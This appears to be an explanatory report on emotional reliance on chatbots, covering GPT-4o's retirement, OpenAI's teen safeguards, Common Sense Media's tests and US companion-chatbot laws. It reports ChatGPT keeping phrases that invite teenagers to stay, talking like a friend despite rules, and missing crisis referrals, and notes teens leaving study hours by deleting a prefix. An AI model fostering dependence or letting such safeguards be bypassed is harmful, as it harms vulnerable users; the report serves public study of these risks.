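*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people showed signs of distress after companies changed or withdrew chatbots they used for companionship. The researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 such events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the changes took effect. Several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed something that supported the relationship, such as access to a particular model, than when it only altered the quality of replies.

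The result is an average across forums, not users. Upset people post more, so the average post can become more distressed without any one member feeling worse. The software that labelled the posts was trained on mental-health forums and may mistake grief over a chatbot for something more serious. Except where people lost access entirely, the researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the average is of little use for judging routine updates. Most platforms on their full list of 30 events were companion products.

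*Large Language Lovers* found that posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had been growing slightly more positive before GPT-5's release and grew less positive after it. The immediate drop was small. The slow decline that followed is harder to attribute to the release, because OpenAI made other changes that autumn.

Losing GPT-4o showed some people how much they had come to rely on it. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described their emotional dependence on ChatGPT and the shock of losing the model that August. Such accounts can show that people were dependent, but to learn whether the model caused the dependence, researchers would need to know what these people were like before they started using it.

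The reverse change, GPT-4o's arrival in May 2024, is closer to a test of drift. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* found that, among Reddit posts asking how people used ChatGPT daily or repeatedly, the share concerning personal and emotional disclosures rose from 16% before the release to 28.8% afterwards. A rise would be expected if the product influenced how people used it, but the people posting also changed over those years, and talking about such use in public may have become more acceptable.

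### Retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models had more personality, with warmth and enthusiasm that users could adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier given a safety reason for preferring GPT-5, saying it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

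The 0.1% was a share of all users, but since August only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, it would be 2% of those who had the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated the group at about 100,000 people. Some of them were building their own copies through the service OpenAI sells to programmers. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the retirement, even though this time users had notice and a warmer successor.

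OpenAI's reasons and the users' case do not directly contradict each other, because a model can comfort many people and also make some of them too reliant on it. Neither the protests nor the usage figures show how many people were comforted or how many became too reliant.

### Routing, reminders and age prediction

Other changes kept the model available but aimed to reduce users' reliance on it. In August 2025 OpenAI began to suggest breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. That September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Some users complained that this cut them off from the model they trusted when they most wanted it.

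OpenAI's October 2025 post estimating how many users show signs of emotional dependence also reported improvements in a new version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found that the new version gave 42% fewer unwanted replies than GPT-4o. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, it behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the GPT-5 released in August. In one example of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, then says it hopes to add to the good things people give them, not replace those people.

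These figures measure replies against OpenAI's own standard, which is not simple to apply, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time when rating replies on sensitive subjects. The company also chose difficult conversations, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. More importantly for drift, a better reply does not necessarily make a user less reliant. Someone who gets a gentle reminder about friends may ring one, or may find the reminder considerate and come back to the assistant the next night.

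In January 2026 OpenAI said it would place users it judged to be under 18 in a more protected version of ChatGPT. Its software estimates age from signs such as when people are active, what they talk about and how old the account is. Adults it mistakes for minors can leave this version by verifying their age, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

### ChatGPT for Teens

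On 18 August 2026 OpenAI went further with a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It is a set of settings and safeguards that ChatGPT switches on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate app or model.

ChatGPT's Study Mode guides students through homework problems with questions and hints, and a reminder can direct them to it if they seem to want a quick answer. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when Study Mode is on by default and quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. They can also receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. ChatGPT suggests breaks and reminds teenagers that it is an AI. It is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

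OpenAI therefore tried to restrain the assistant's manner, but none of the protections it announced limits memory, which stays on by default in most places for teenagers whose parents link accounts. This priority is sensible if manner matters more than memory, as the trials suggest. However, a stored note could still bring a student's parents into an algebra lesson, as it did for the sixteen-year-old. Study Mode would have helped her work out her own quadratics, but its design would not have stopped her from adding that she was going to fail.

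### A failed test and OpenAI's reply

Seven weeks after the launch, Common Sense Media rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had run a set of prompts in July and early August and repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. The table compares OpenAI's promises with the results in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

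| What OpenAI promised | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| No sexual roleplay | ChatGPT refused explicit requests |
| No encouragement of dependence, no claimed feelings | It still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person |
| Alerts to parents in high-risk situations | No alerts on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and some on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations |
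| Guided study in place of quick answers | Students could choose "Show me the answer", or leave a parent's study hours by deleting a short prefix |
| Automatic placement of under-18s | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even after a tester said they were 13 |

After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer testers to help in more than a quarter of the mental-health conversations that called for it. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from inside the institute, describes testers discussing self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour without the parent receiving an alert.

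OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The objection may be partly right about the alerts. If the software uses weeks of conversation to decide whether to alert a parent, tests on new accounts will understate how well it works for long-standing users. But a teenager in crisis may also have a new account, and few parents would guess that an alert depends on how long their child has been in trouble. The objection applies less to the missed referrals, which concern how ChatGPT replied to the message it had just received.

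Repeating the same prompts before and after a launch is a good way to find out what changed in the product. It can't show whether teenagers confide less, because the teenagers involved were testers following a plan. The institute receives some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it alone controls its results.

In the tests, the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking, but it kept other phrases that invited them to stay, even in conversations about a crisis. People often responded to such follow-up questions in the histories that Karnam and colleagues gathered, so dropping them should make a homework session less likely to drift into personal matters.

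### Two companies' rules on reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. Both companies let the assistant offer emotional support and want it to encourage people's other relationships, but they define the limits of that support differently.

The most specific rules in OpenAI's Model Spec concern teenagers. ChatGPT must not say it has feelings for them, imply that it is physically present, or claim to be conscious. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section for users of all ages on respecting real-world ties. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

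Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The document compares the right kind of engagement to that of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

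Anthropic's test suits adults who have thought about their habits, and it avoids treating every regular user as a problem. It is harder to apply to people who drift into personal use without noticing, because they have not reflected on it. Claude would have to guess what they would think if they did, often from a single conversation. OpenAI's rules for teenagers avoid that guess, but a student could still turn first to an assistant that follows all of them when she has troubles, because it can be patient, well informed and available at any hour without claiming to have feelings.

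### What counts as a companion in law

Two American states have laws written for companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Whether either law applies to a homework assistant depends on how it defines a companion. The definitions compared here are the ones the states first enacted.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Central test | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" |
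| Memory across sessions | Not named, though the definition mentions sustaining a relationship "across multiple interactions" | Named: the system retains information from earlier sessions |
| Human-like replies | Named: "adaptive, human-like responses" | Not named as such, but the system asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue |
| Exempt task tools | Bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity tied to source information, or technical assistance | Systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and some business systems |

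California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The student's assistant replies like a person, and by October it was clearly meeting a social need. It could have done so in September, when she asked only about algebra, so on a plain reading the law covered it from her first question. The exemption probably does not help the company, because people use a general-purpose assistant for far more than technical help. A tutoring program that discussed only maths would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

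New York's definition depends on how a product is designed, and lists three features that a companion combines. The assistant showed all three when it kept a note about the student's parents, responded to a question about two equations by asking whether the house was quieter, and had late-night conversations with her. But the company could argue that it designed and marketed the assistant for tasks, and that these features are by-products. OpenAI's stated aim of "warmth without selfhood" would support that defence, while advertising an assistant's knowledge of a user's relationships would weaken it. The outcome is less certain than in California, even though New York's three features describe what happened to her more exactly.

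Memory also matters more in New York than in California, because New York's definition requires a feature that an assistant with no stored information would lack. In California, a lawyer could argue that an assistant with no memory cannot sustain a relationship, but in the law that ability follows the words "including by", so it may be an example rather than a requirement.

If the laws do apply, they require fairly little of the assistant on an ordinary evening. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a notice that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. When the company knows a user is a minor, California requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is talking to an AI and should take a break. These timed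 reminders address a single very long session. The student would never see them, because her use changed over weeks of opening the app most nights for much less than three hours.

The word "knows" could also matter in California. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT acknowledged a tester's statement that they were 13 but left the account in the adult version. A court might have to decide whether a company knows something that a user has told only its chatbot.

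### The federal inquiry and laws on therapy

The US Federal Trade Commission used a broader category than New York did. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's developer to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The commission described chatbots that generally communicate "like a friend or confidant", so its inquiry covered makers of general-purpose assistants as well as the maker of a companion product. The inquiry did not include Anthropic, whose terms exclude minors.

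The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can order companies to provide internal records that outside researchers lack, including any tests of how a design change affects the time teenagers spend with a chatbot.

Other state laws in force regulate therapy rather than companionship. Utah's, from May 2025, covers chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they can. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. A general-purpose assistant that consoles a student about her parents while helping her with equations fits neither description well, because nobody offered her therapy and she wasn't looking for it.
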